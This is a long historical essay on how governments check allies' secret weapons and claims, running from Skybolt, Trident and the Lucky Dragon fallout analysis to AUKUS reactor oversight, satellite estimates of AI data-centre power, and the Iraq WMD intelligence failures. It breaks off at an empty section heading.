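Macmillan and Eisenhower discussed Britain's purchase of Skybolt missiles on 28 March without aides, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*. In the *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Eisenhower offered to supply the missiles without warheads from 1965, provided their development succeeded in time. In June, the two defence ministers agreed that Britain would have full access to the necessary information and could send scientists to work on the project. Britain intended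 to order about 100 missiles if Skybolt worked and fitted its bombers.

The United States wanted a Scottish base for submarines carrying Polaris, its new sea-launched missile. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* had recommended linking the base to Skybolt. Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, saw the same connection. According to the catalogue entry for *PREM 11/3257*, a Prime Minister's Office file, he advised ministers on getting an American commitment to Skybolt or, if it was abandoned, to something else. The June memorandum promised only "every reasonable effort" on Skybolt and named no substitute.

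Britain sent its experts. In May, Solly Zuckerman (1960), the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, had suggested in *Minute, SZ to the Minister of Defence, 16/5/60* that the most attractive offer to the Americans would be the services of some of Britain's best engineers and scientists. He saw the offer as a way to show partnership as well as to learn about the missile.

Britain monitored Skybolt more closely than most customers monitor a foreign weapon before buying it. Hansard (1963) records that thirteen British scientists and engineers worked inside the US Air Force's project organisation, three of them at the main contractor, Douglas Aircraft. Another 53 specialists visited. The RAF had 76 people in the United States on Skybolt duties, at a cost of about £250,000 including their families. London received monthly progress reports and many other reports on particular problems.

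### What Washington's advisers thought

On 20 July 1960, six weeks after the ministers' agreement, the Missiles Panel of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee finished a secret report, *The Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile Program* (1960). The panel started from the work of an earlier Pentagon committee, which had concluded that Skybolt could not meet the Air Force's requirements on time, if at all. A less ambitious missile was probably possible by 1964, but developing it would cost about $500 million, roughly three times the Air Force's estimate.

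The panel thought these conclusions still held, but its main objection was that the United States did not need Skybolt. Polaris and Minuteman, a land-based missile, could already do most of the job, and Skybolt would not force the Soviet Union to build any new kind of defence. Only 2 or 3% of the money had been spent, so the panel advised seriously considering cancellation before more was spent.

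The panel added, without a detailed study, that Skybolt looked a poor choice for the RAF too. British bombers lacked the range to wait in the air with their missiles, and on the ground they were likely to have less warning of an attack than American ones. Britain could have checked both points with its own data. The panel also recognised that cancellation might embarrass Britain, and it warned that exchanges of staff were deepening the American commitment. The British specialists were therefore making Skybolt politically harder to cancel as well as reporting on it.

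In London that June, the defence minister, Harold Watkinson, had praised the "complete frankness" of his talks in Washington (Hansard, 1960). But N.Z. Press Association's *New Missile For Britain Will Be Costly* reported him as saying that nobody could be sure Skybolt would be completely successful. By December, Parliament had heard rumours that an expert committee had expressed grave doubts about the missile in a report to Kennedy, the president-elect. Marcus Lipton, an MP, asked whether ministers had tried to see the report. The junior aviation minister replied that the project was "going according to plan" (Hansard, 1960).

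British officials were not necessarily ignorant of Skybolt's problems. The Zuckerman Archive's catalogue, *CSA. Skybolt*, describes correspondence about costs, recurring technical difficulties and the different attitudes in London and Washington. It also mentions anxiety that a cancellation so soon after Parliament's approval would embarrass the government. Ministers with that worry had little reason to tell the Commons about their experts' doubts.

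In May 1961, Brown, the Pentagon's research director, judged the engineering more favourably in *Report on Project #41* (1961). After a two-day review at the project office, his team saw no reason for serious doubt that Skybolt could work, and expected it in service by the end of 1964. But they criticised the management and found that the Air Force had cut tests to save money. For instance, it had dropped rocket-sled trials of the guidance system, which every other ballistic missile's guidance had gone through. Brown called the case for arming American B-52 bombers with Skybolt "very marginal" and advised against a decision to produce it for them.

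British politicians were looking at less informative evidence. Three days before Brown's report, Peter Thorneycroft, then minister of aviation, told the Commons that he was as confident about Skybolt as the defence minister was. Another MP suggested that Kennedy had shown his own confidence by giving the project more money (Hansard). The project did get an extra $50 million, but Brown's report shows that it also had new spending ceilings, which had led to the cuts in testing.

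By the end of 1961, the main issue was price. In *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961), Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Air Force that he was dissatisfied with its rising estimates. He ignored the money already spent and divided the remaining $1.55 billion by the 704 missiles that would be on alert, which came to $2.2 million each, compared with about $4 million for another Minuteman. Skybolt was cheaper, but he wanted it to be much cheaper because Minuteman missiles sat in hardened, scattered silos, which the Soviet Union would have to attack separately from the bomber bases. He thought Skybolt was useful mainly for destroying air defences ahead of the bombers and was a poor weapon for retaliating against cities, while Britain wanted it chiefly for retaliation.

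### Cancellation and the late success

McNamara warned the British in early November 1962 that he might cancel Skybolt. On 11 December he met Thorneycroft, by then defence minister, in London. According to TIME's *The Scrap over Skybolt*, he told Thorneycroft that the missile was extremely complex and a year late. All five flight tests had failed, three because of the first stage and two because the second did not fire. Skybolt's supporters replied that nearly all missiles, including Polaris, had failed their early tests.

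A rough calculation shows that they had a point. Suppose that a missile which will eventually work fails 60% of its early flights, while a hopeless one fails 95%. Five failures in a row multiply the odds that the missile is hopeless by (0.95/0.60)⁵, or about 10. On 22 December, the day after Macmillan and Kennedy ended a meeting at Nassau in the Bahamas, the Air Force successfully flew a sixth Skybolt. On the same assumptions, one success multiplies the odds that the missile will eventually work by 0.40/0.05, or 8, which nearly cancels out the five failures.

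This success strengthened the case that Skybolt could be made to work, but it did not show whether Skybolt was worth its price. In January, about a month after the decision, Thorneycroft told the Commons that he had received a technical report on the recent test, in which British experts confirmed the official American account.

Many people in Britain suspected that the technical problems were an excuse. *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes how Macmillan's government accused Kennedy's of trying to end Britain's independent nuclear force. The Spectator's *Danger* (1962) had passed on a similar hint from an American aviation magazine. The suspicion had some basis, because Herter's memorandum of 1960 had already shown that Washington wanted fewer independent nuclear programmes in the alliance. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before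 NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) records that McNamara intended to present "the strongest possible case" for the technical decision. He expected to reach that conclusion, so the British had reason to discount his argument for it.

McNamara probably cancelled Skybolt mainly for reasons of cost and usefulness, rather than to end the British nuclear force. The earlier American papers show that the science panel advised considering cancellation before Kennedy was elected, and that McNamara set his price limit in a memorandum to his own Air Force a year before the crisis. Washington then agreed at Nassau to sell Britain Polaris, a better missile for retaliation, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had wanted to end the British force. Kennedy's public remark that the engineering had been "beyond us" overstated the technical case for cancellation, given what Brown had found.

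### Why the experts were not enough

In March 1963, Kennedy asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. *Report to JFK* (Neustadt, 1999) is based on his report, which stayed classified for thirty years. It traces the crisis to a huge misunderstanding, in which Macmillan assumed that Washington would go ahead with Skybolt and sell it to him. For a month after the November warning, McNamara expected the British to ask for Polaris, while Thorneycroft waited for him to offer it. In a later memorandum, Neustadt (1964) used "a Skybolt" to mean a conflict of interests made worse because each government misreads the other's internal pressures and procedures.

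According to the American record from the National Security Archive (1962), Macmillan said at Nassau that he had heard doubts about Skybolt from time to time but had assumed that rival firms or services were spreading them, as they did in Britain. That was a sensible way to treat gossip from the US Navy, but not doubts from McNamara's office, which controlled the budget. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Britain Given Ample Warning On Skybolt* quoted American officials as saying that the problems had been clear for months. Thorneycroft later said that his department had been kept fully informed of problems as they arose.

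Britain's specialists also worked mostly with the US Air Force, which wanted the missile, and even the reports from Douglas reached London through it. Britain's right to "necessary information on the project" covered the motor and the guidance system, but probably not secret advice to the president on whether America needed the missile. By 1962, a British economist with good contacts in McNamara's office and current Minuteman prices would have been more useful than another guidance engineer.

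The engineers may well have been right. In Hansard (1964), a Conservative MP claimed that British experts from Farnborough, the government's aircraft research centre, would testify that Skybolt could have worked if the Americans had wanted it to. His account was secondhand and he had a political point to make, but Brown's review had reached much the same conclusion. Britain could have checked the engineering, the cost estimates and the missile's usefulness to the RAF, but it could not have made the United States buy a weapon that McNamara considered poor value.

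Britain could not easily have continued Skybolt alone either. The Americans offered to pay part of the remaining development costs, but Thorneycroft, the defence minister, refused, partly because of the "great difficulty of monitoring so complex a project from thousands of miles away". Britain had about as many people watching Skybolt as it could hope to have, and he still did not trust them to keep the programme under control. The most useful protection would have been the substitute clause that Caccia had discussed. Without it, Macmillan had to appeal at Nassau to what he called a gentlemen's understanding, and he got Polaris because Kennedy chose to honour it.

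### Trident and inherited errors

Britain replaced Polaris with another American missile, Trident, in the 1990s. British submarines draw their missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains at Kings Bay in Georgia. Britain builds the warheads itself at Aldermaston.

In January 2024, a Trident missile test-fired from the submarine HMS Vanguard fell into the sea nearby. The defence secretary, Grant Shapps, told Parliament that the fault was specific to the event and had no implications for the other missiles. He mentioned more than 190 successful Trident tests, nearly all of them American. But the previous British test, in 2016, had also failed. If each launch had an independent 2% chance of failing, two consecutive launches would both fail about once in 2,500 pairs. An expert would want to know whether the two British launches had something in common. Officials on the joint programme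 may have had a good answer, but the government withheld the details on national security grounds.

Britain has more control over its assessment of the warhead. Aldermaston employs its own designers, has worked with Norway on confirming warheads without revealing their design, and decides whether the British stockpile is safe and reliable. It makes that decision without nuclear explosions, using computer models, studies of ageing materials and smaller experiments. However, there is evidence that the British warhead closely resembles the American W76, and Britain has spent much of its warhead money in the United States.

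If British experts learned the subject from American data, they may repeat American mistakes. Suppose American reviewers miss 10% of serious flaws. A fully independent British team that also missed 10% would leave only 1% undiscovered. But if half of the American misses came from an error in data that both teams used, the British would miss all of those and 10% of the other misses, leaving 5.5% undiscovered. The second team would still be worth having, but it would be much less reassuring than a fully independent one.

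The American Castle Bravo test in 1954 shows how such an error can persist until someone runs an experiment. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion. It added a great deal, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction. An ally that checked the calculation using the same assumption would have confirmed the wrong answer.

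Britain can still do some experiments of this kind. At Aldermaston, a laser called Orion heats tiny samples to extreme temperatures and pressures. Under a 2010 treaty, Britain and France share a site at Valduc in Burgundy, where each can X-ray imploding warhead materials without a nuclear explosion and without showing the other its results. These experiments give British scientists data that the United States does not control. The experiments can reveal a mistake about how a material behaves, but they cannot test a complete warhead. For that, Aldermaston relies on models and data from past explosions. Of Britain's 45 nuclear tests, 24 took place in Nevada, and Britain had to stop testing when the United States did in 1992.

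### A regulator for somebody else's reactor

Australia has to build its expertise almost from nothing. It operates a research reactor but has never had a nuclear power station. Under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United States and Britain, it plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build others with British reactors. The reactors will arrive as sealed units that Australia will not refuel, and their designs are among the American and British navies' most closely guarded secrets.

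A 2024 Australian law set up a separate naval nuclear safety regulator to license and inspect work involving the reactors. The regulator answers to the defence minister, whose department also wants the submarines to arrive on time. Its staff can receive classified information under an agreement between the three governments, but cannot publish it or show it to an outside reactor specialist without permission. Australian sailors and engineers are already training in American schools and shipyards. This should help them recognise a poor weld or an incomplete safety case, though at first they will know mainly what the suppliers have taught them.

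The regulator will probably have to rely on American and British reviews for most of the reactor design and concentrate on what it can inspect. It can examine maintenance and workers' radiation doses, and test whether crews follow procedures. For decades, Australian authorities have used their own instruments to measure radiation around visiting nuclear-powered warships.

For emergency planning, Australia has used a "reference accident", which assumes that a warship's reactor has failed badly. Planners estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what dose people near the berth would receive. They can then rule out an unsuitable harbour without proving that the reactor design is unsafe. However, the size of the assumed release depends on how well the reactor's containment would hold, which the supplier knows best. To judge how likely such an accident is, Australia will need the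 operating and incident records of the American and British navies, because normal radiation readings around a submarine that is working properly reveal little about that risk.

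## Measuring physical traces from outside

Some secret technologies leave traces that spread beyond the holder's control. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, sends a pressure wave through the air and scatters radioactive atoms downwind. Reactors and large computing centres give off heat, and factories need roofs and power lines. Australia can measure the radiation beside a submarine's hull without asking the American or British navy. An outsider who measures such a trace has the raw data and can repeat the analysis.

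An outsider can use a physical trace to check the holder's claim only if the trace would look different were the claim false, and only if the outsider knows what was normal before the trace appeared. In March 1954, Japanese scientists found such a trace on a fishing boat, and American officials would not tell them what the trace contained.

### The Lucky Dragon

On 1 March, the 23 men aboard the tuna trawler Lucky Dragon saw a flash in the western sky. A gritty white dust later fell on them for two hours. They were about 87 miles east of Bikini Atoll, where the United States had just exploded Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb whose designers had misjudged lithium-7. The men reached their home port, Yaizu, on 14 March with burnt skin and hair falling out in clumps.

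Part of their catch had already gone to Osaka. Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026) recounts how Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist at the city's medical university, ran a radiation counter over the fish in the market. An ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts per minute, but the trawler's tuna gave as many as 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. A count that averages 25 usually varies by only about five from one minute to the next, so Nishiwaki could rule out chance immediately without needing to know anything about the bomb.

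The American account came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American bombs. On 31 March, in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he blamed the men's skin lesions on chemicals in the coral dust rather than radioactivity. He also said that the only contaminated fish were those in the trawler's open hold, and that any radioactivity in the ocean currents would be "completely undetectible within 500 miles or less".

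Strauss also claimed that the boat must have been "well within the danger area" around the test, but his evidence did not support this. He relied on a report that the skipper had heard the explosion six minutes after seeing the flash. In warm air, sound travels about 77 miles in six minutes. Distillations places the boat 14 miles outside the area, which would put the boundary on that side roughly 73 miles from the explosion. The skipper's report would therefore have put the boat close to the boundary even if he had timed the sound perfectly, and an error of half a minute would have shifted the estimate by six miles.

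Nishiwaki wrote to the AEC to ask which radioactive elements were in the dust, because the men's doctors needed to know, but he never got an answer. Washington was more concerned about who could get near the boat. In *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Japan*, Dulles (1954) told his diplomats that American security required access to the vessel to be "restricted and controlled" as far as possible, and suggested that an offer to decontaminate it might help. Decontamination would have protected people in Yaizu, but it would also have removed the ash. Nishiwaki collected his samples on 17 March, before any such restrictions or decontamination took effect.

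The United States now wanted evidence that Japan held. Japanese doctors limited American access to the patients, and in a second telegram to the embassy that April, Dulles (1954) wondered whether the Japanese had "something to hide". The embassy replied that direct access would probably require some form of coercion, and advised against attempting it unless Washington was prepared to follow through. Strauss had told the public that the fishermen's blood counts were comparable to those of American weather staff on the nearby islands, but conceded that American doctors had not properly examined the fishermen. One of the fishermen, the radio operator Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

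### What the chemists found in the ash

Kenjiro Kimura's laboratory at the University of Tokyo began analysing the ash on 18 March, at the request of the university hospital. Nobutaka Ikeda, a member of the laboratory, later recalled that he and about a dozen colleagues worked for several days and nights, aware that a mistake would disgrace Japanese science (Okuaki 2019, *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments*).

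The ash was mostly calcium hydroxide formed from coral. Each gram still produced about 14 million radioactive decays per second on 23 April, but the radioactive elements weighed far too little to handle by themselves. Chemists therefore add a small amount of the ordinary form of an element, called a carrier. The radioactive atoms behave the same way chemically, so they settle out of the solution with it. The group also passed dissolved ash through a resin that holds some elements more tightly than others, so they wash out at different times. The chemist then measures what radiation each portion gives off and how quickly it fades, which together identify the *nuclide*, an atom with a particular number of protons and neutrons. *Radiochemical Analysis of "Bikini Ashes" fallen on Board the No.5 Fukuryu Maru* (Kimura, Minami and colleagues, 1954) reports that the group had detected 17 nuclides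 by 31 March, the day of Strauss's statement.

The most informative nuclide they eventually confirmed was uranium-237. It behaves chemically like any other uranium but has a half-life of 6.75 days. Only about 17% of the original amount was left when the analysis began, and less than 0.01% would have remained by the end of May. In late March, uranium still accounted for about a fifth of the ash's radioactivity.

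Uranium-237 forms when a fast neutron hits uranium-238, the common natural form, and knocks out another neutron:

$$^{238}\text{U} + n \rightarrow {}^{237}\text{U} + 2n$$

The incoming neutron needs at least about 6 million electronvolts of energy. Neutrons from fission average about 2 million, and only a few per cent of them exceed 6 million. The fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, produces neutrons of 14 million. An ordinary fission bomb could have produced a trace of uranium-237, but such a large amount pointed to many fusion neutrons striking uranium-238. *Reporting to Europe the suffering from radiation exposure* (Yamazaki, 2013) describes uranium-237 as the sign of a "dirty bomb", a bomb that produces heavy fallout.

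Several universities studied the contamination and shared their results by telephone, but their figures did not always match. Kimura's group found that the ash's radioactivity was proportional to its age raised to the power −1.37, so it dropped to 39% of its previous level each time the age doubled. A Kyoto University survey, *Radioactive Contamination of the No.5 Fukuryu Maru*, listed exponents from about −1.2 to −1.7 from several laboratories. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the laboratories had measured different materials over different periods, including white ash, insoluble residue and the boat itself. Listing the results side by side let readers see how much the exponent depended on the sample.

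### From Yaizu to Joseph Rotblat

Nishiwaki lectured around Europe with his American wife, Jane, from July to November 1954. Osaka groups that opposed the hydrogen bomb helped pay for the trip. At a radiobiology conference in Liège in late August, he met Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the American bomb project during the war, and gave him a memorandum on the ash.

People generally understood a hydrogen bomb to be a small fission bomb that set off a much larger fusion reaction. Fusion leaves few radioactive fragments, so such a weapon should have been fairly clean for its size. Rotblat used the figures from the boat to estimate the total radioactive material from the explosion, and found far more than this design should have produced. He concluded that the bomb had an outer shell of ordinary uranium, which the fusion neutrons had split. Hodgson (1955) summarised the argument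 for general readers in *The Hydrogen Bomb*, explaining that most of the energy came from fission in the shell.

Fallout lands unevenly, so an estimate for the entire explosion based on dust from one deck could easily have been wrong by a large factor. But the uranium-237 was separate evidence for the same explanation, and later published histories agree that much of Bravo's energy came from uranium-238. Rotblat could work out from the ash what had reacted and roughly how much, but not the bomb's detailed design.

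*Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons* (Mizukawa, 2015) dates Rotblat's conclusion to October. In December, Rotblat told the philosopher Bertrand Russell about it. Russell broadcast a warning on the BBC and the next year issued a manifesto against nuclear weapons with Albert Einstein. The AEC published detailed fallout figures on 15 February 1955, just after the physicist Ralph Lapp had published an article on the subject using only unclassified information (Federation of American Scientists, *Fall-Out*, 1955).

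### The survey of the Pacific

The Japanese government was less eager to challenge Washington than its scientists were. On 9 April, with the American ambassador in the audience, Foreign Minister Katsuo Okazaki said that Japan would not ask the United States to stop the tests. He considered them indispensable to Japan's security. According to Okuaki, only the Fisheries Agency planned a survey of the sea around Bikini. Its ship, the Shunkotsu Maru, left in mid-May with 22 scientists and returned on 4 July.

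They passed water from different depths through fine filters. Most of the radioactivity went through, so it was dissolved. The highest reading was 7,025 counts per minute per litre. The counter registered about one decay in 13, so the true rate was about 91,000 decays per minute per litre, more than a hundred times the natural radioactivity of seawater. *On the Distribution of Radioactivity in the Sea around Bikini Atoll* (Miyake, Sugiura and Kameda, 1955) gives the location of this reading as 570 km west of Bikini in the abstract and 450 km west in the main text.

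Neither distance would contradict Strauss's claim about 500 miles (about 800 km). Better evidence against it came from water some 2,000 km from Bikini, which had more than 1,000 decays a minute per litre. The United States had set off five more bombs by mid-May, so the contamination did not necessarily come from Bravo, but Strauss's claim had covered any radioactivity falling in the test area. The radioactivity had travelled in the North Equatorial Current and spread out less than the AEC expected. The scientists also found it in plankton, in the small fish that eat plankton, and in the organs of tuna.

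Some of the American error was probably sincere. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Distillations that the AEC had expected the cloud from such a large bomb to carry most of its radioactivity into the stratosphere, where it would decay for weeks or months before coming down. Okuaki thinks the AEC knew the sea could be contaminated, lacked good data, and for political reasons declared the water safe. An ally could know that the claim about the ocean was wrong without deciding between these explanations.

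The Americans took the Japanese measurements seriously. *Operation Troll*, the report of a later American survey, acknowledges that Yasuo Miyake gave them to the AEC's Merril Eisenbud before publication, at a conference in Tokyo that November. The survey crossed the Pacific in early 1955 and found low levels of radioactivity over a wide area. The most contaminated tuna had less than 1% of the permissible level for food. By then the radioactivity had been decaying and mixing for most of a year, so the result is weak evidence of how contaminated the fish landed in the summer of 1954 were.

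The US Food and Drug Administration had set a limit of 100 counts per minute for imported tuna, and Japan adopted it at the AEC's suggestion. By the end of June, hundreds of boats had set off the counters at Japanese ports, and officials had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna. Eisenbud said he had not seen one radioactive fish in his two weeks in Japan, though the Food and Drug Administration found several contaminated shipments in California. The United States then pressed Japan to raise the limit to 500. In late December Japan agreed, and told local governments to stop checking fish. Two weeks later, the United States paid $2 million in compensation without admitting liability. The tuna market recovered, but without inspections nobody at the docks could tell whether the fish were still contaminated.

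### Warships in the harbour

Ten years after Bravo, Japan agreed to let American nuclear-powered submarines visit its ports. Washington would not share the reactor designs or let Japanese inspectors aboard to study them. Instead it assured Japan, as it did other host governments, that the ships would follow the same safety rules as in American ports and would discharge nothing that measurably increased the harbour's background radioactivity. The assurances did not cover whether the ships carried nuclear weapons, which Washington would neither confirm nor deny. Japan could check the assurance about discharges without boarding, by measuring radioactivity in the harbour. But because that assurance ruled out only measurable increases, its strength depended on how sensitive the host country's detectors were.

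On 6 May 1968, a Japanese monitoring boat near the submarine USS Swordfish in Sasebo recorded radiation 10 to 20 times the normal level. The US Navy denied discharging radioactive water, and the American side suggested that electrical interference might have affected the detector. Japanese experts suspected the submarine but could not prove it was the source. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato said that nuclear-powered ships could not return until their safety was assured. Visits resumed later that year, after the United States promised not to discharge reactor coolant in Japanese ports under normal circumstances.

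Comparison with normal readings from Sasebo showed that something unusual had happened, but a simple radiation count cannot identify the cause. Reactor coolant typically contains cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons hit metal worn from the pipes. Finding it in a water sample taken soon enough would have been strong evidence of a leak, since electrical interference would have left nothing in the water. But a small discharge in a harbour disperses within hours, unlike the ash that chemists could keep testing for weeks in 1954.

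Japan therefore needed regular laboratory analysis as well as detectors, and it relied on one contractor, the Japan Analytical Chemistry Research Institute, for much of that analysis. In January 1974, the Communist politician Tetsuzo Fuwa revealed in parliament that the institute had fabricated results. It had submitted the same measurement graphs for different samples. Submarine visits stopped for about six months, and the government replaced the institute with the new Japan Chemical Analysis Center.

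A fabricated normal reading can hide a leak at the time, and it also becomes part of the baseline for judging later readings. The institute had given the government the result both Tokyo and Washington wanted, so neither had much reason to look closely. A government can protect itself by sending halves of the same sample to two laboratories that do not know about each other, and by secretly including some samples with known radioactivity. These precautions are a small burden compared with losing years of data.

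Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority uses fixed detectors, patrol boats and samples of water and seabed mud to monitor radiation at Yokosuka, Sasebo and White Beach in Okinawa, the three ports where US nuclear-powered warships call. In 2006, analysts found traces of cobalt-58 and cobalt-60 in water taken near the submarine USS Honolulu as it left Yokosuka. The amounts were harmless, and officials did not conclude that the submarine was the source.

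The monitoring missed another leak completely. In 2008, the US Navy told Japan that USS Houston had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japanese ports. The total was less than half a microcurie (about 18,500 decays per second). If all of it had entered one harbour basin 500 metres square and 10 metres deep, the natural potassium in the seawater would have produced about 30 billion decays per second, over a million times as many. Japan's instruments could rule out a dangerous leak, but Japan had to rely on the Navy to learn of one this small.

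Australian authorities compare samples taken before and after a ship visits, and run detectors near the berth while it is there. Comparing samples will become harder from 2027, when up to four American submarines and one British one are due to start rotating through HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth. A submarine will be in port much of the time, leaving few chances to take clean "before" samples, so surveys done before the rotation begins will have to serve as the baseline for many years.

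### Data centres from above

Large AI data centres are easy to detect from outside. The largest cover many hectares and use as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of the buildings, substations and rows of cooling fans. Local authorities often publish construction permits, and air-quality permits list the gas turbines at sites that generate their own power.

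The research group Epoch AI combines such evidence to estimate the size of the biggest sites. In September 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2, the Memphis-area site built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Outside evidence is not normally precise enough to justify three digits.

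An analyst can count a site's cooling fans and measure their diameter in a picture, but cannot see how fast they turn or how much the air warms, so estimates of the heat they remove span a wide range. The heat a fan removes each second is the mass of air it moves in that time, multiplied by the air's heat capacity and its rise in temperature. A fan that moves 20 cubic metres of air a second removes about 360 kilowatts if the air warms by 15°C, so 2,000 of them would remove about 720 megawatts. If the air warms by only 10°C, the total falls to 480 megawatts, and at 20°C it rises to 960. A permit that names the model of cooler narrows this range considerably.

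Other clues have different weaknesses. The transformers in a substation limit the power a site can draw from the grid, but not the power it can generate with its own turbines. Counting coolers or finished buildings can overstate a site's computing capacity, because companies install spare coolers and may finish a building months before they fill it with chips. Thermal images can show which units are running, but only at the moment the satellite passes. The best estimates rely on several clues that agree and on a series of images that starts before construction, which provides a baseline.

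Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty. If each chip, with its share of servers, networking and cooling, uses 2 kilowatts, then 946 megawatts could run about 470,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts, a reasonable figure for an older generation, it could run about 680,000, though each would be slower. If the 470,000 newer chips each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a 90-day training run could use at most about 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations. An ally can use a limit like this to question a claim that a company trained a model of a given size at a given place and time.

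An allied government cannot use the ceiling to work out what the model can do. The same chips may be training a model, answering customers' questions or repeating a failed experiment. Developers also keep getting better results from the same amount of computing, and they can improve a finished model with methods that barely change electricity use. Fallout from the Bravo test contained uranium-237 produced by particular reactions inside the bomb, so analysts could learn about the bomb's design from it. A chip's heat provides no comparable evidence about a model's abilities, because it is much the same whether or not the model can break into a hospital network.

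## Checking claims about another country

An ally checking a claim about a third country seldom has physical evidence, such as fallout to analyse or cooling fans to count, and the accused government usually denies the claim. The ally can use its own intelligence services or rely on international inspectors.

Intelligence services can work without the accused country's consent, but they take years to build, and their governments can rarely publish what they find. Inspectors can enter buildings, take samples, question engineers and publish the results, but they need a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution. The host government must also let them in, which Cuba's refused to do in 1962.

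### France's own satellites

France sent more than 10,000 troops to the 1991 Gulf War but had no military imaging satellites. Its civilian SPOT satellites could not distinguish objects smaller than about 10 metres across. French commanders depended on American pictures for anything more detailed, and the Americans decided which ones to share and when. Pierre Joxe, the defence minister, said after the war that France would have been almost blind without allied intelligence.

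France had started work on a military satellite, Helios, in the 1980s. The Gulf War made space intelligence a higher priority, and in 1992 Defence Minister Pierre Joxe created a military intelligence directorate. Helios 1A went into orbit in July 1995. Italy paid about 14% of the cost and Spain about 7%. The satellite could pick out details about a metre across. A lorry measuring 10 metres by 2.5 fills a quarter of one SPOT pixel but about 25 Helios pixels, which is enough to tell it from a shed.

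In September 1996, the United States fired cruise missiles at Iraq after Iraqi troops moved into the Kurdish north. According to French accounts, images from France's Helios satellite did not support the US description of the troop movements. France stayed out of the operation, though it had political reasons to do so anyway.

The second generation of Helios satellites cost about €2 billion. Even a very good satellite mostly photographs roofs, roads and vehicles, so it can show a lorry outside a warehouse but not whether the lorry carries seed or equipment for growing anthrax.

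### What the allies knew about Iraq

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons and had sought uranium in Africa. In October, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American, British and Australian forces invaded the following March. An American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

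Most allies had little evidence of their own about Iraqi weapons. Australia got nearly all its intelligence on them from the United States and Britain, and the Dutch services had hardly any sources in Iraq. Britain had informants but also used reports from other services. Everyone relied on the files of UN inspectors, who had left Iraq in December 1998. Those files listed weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed, and many analysts assumed that Iraq still had them.

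The most damaging informant was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He reached Germany in 1999, asked for asylum and told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on lorries fitted out to make biological weapons. The BND would not let the Americans question him, but it sent summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about 100 reports based on them. Britain also received his story from a partner service. In autumn 2002, a German official warned a CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up.

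Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and cited four human sources. Curveball had supplied most of the detail. Another of the four was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator the year before, but the warning did not reach the people who checked the speech.

UN inspectors could test one part of Curveball's story. He had said that lorries entered one end of a warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, and left by the other. Inspectors went there a few days after Powell's speech and found a wall across the route. American analysts had already seen the wall in satellite pictures but had dismissed it as a possible Iraqi trick. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the laboratories.

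### The uranium letters and the aluminium tubes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN system, returned to Iraq in November 2002. The next month, the US State Department accused Iraq of hiding an attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence. The US government provided copies of the documents on 4 February 2003, almost seven weeks later.

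The IAEA's Iraq team soon found mistakes in the Niger documents. A letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited Niger's 1965 constitution, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999. The IAEA compared the letterheads and signatures with genuine ones and consulted outside experts. On 7 March it told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The Americans had held copies since the previous October and could have caught such errors by checking a list of Niger's ministers.

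The forgeries did not settle whether Iraq had ever tried to buy uranium in Africa. Britain said its own claim rested on other intelligence, which it had not shared even with Washington. The IAEA had never seen this intelligence either, so it could not test it. President Bush had nevertheless cited the British claim in his address to Congress that January, when American officials had doubts about their own evidence. On this point, the United States, the dominant holder, was relying on its ally's unchecked assessment.

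The IAEA also investigated Iraq's attempt to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter atoms. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes were 81 millimetres wide, the same width as a rocket Iraq already made, and their walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, about three times what a centrifuge of that kind would normally need.

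The best argument that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges was that it had demanded more precise dimensions than a cheap rocket seemed to require. Satellite images could not show why, but inspectors questioned the engineers and examined tubes, design drawings and purchasing records. They found that the engineers had kept tightening the specifications while trying to improve the rockets. Thirteen days before the invasion, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were meant for anything but rockets.

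### The British, Australian and Dutch inquiries

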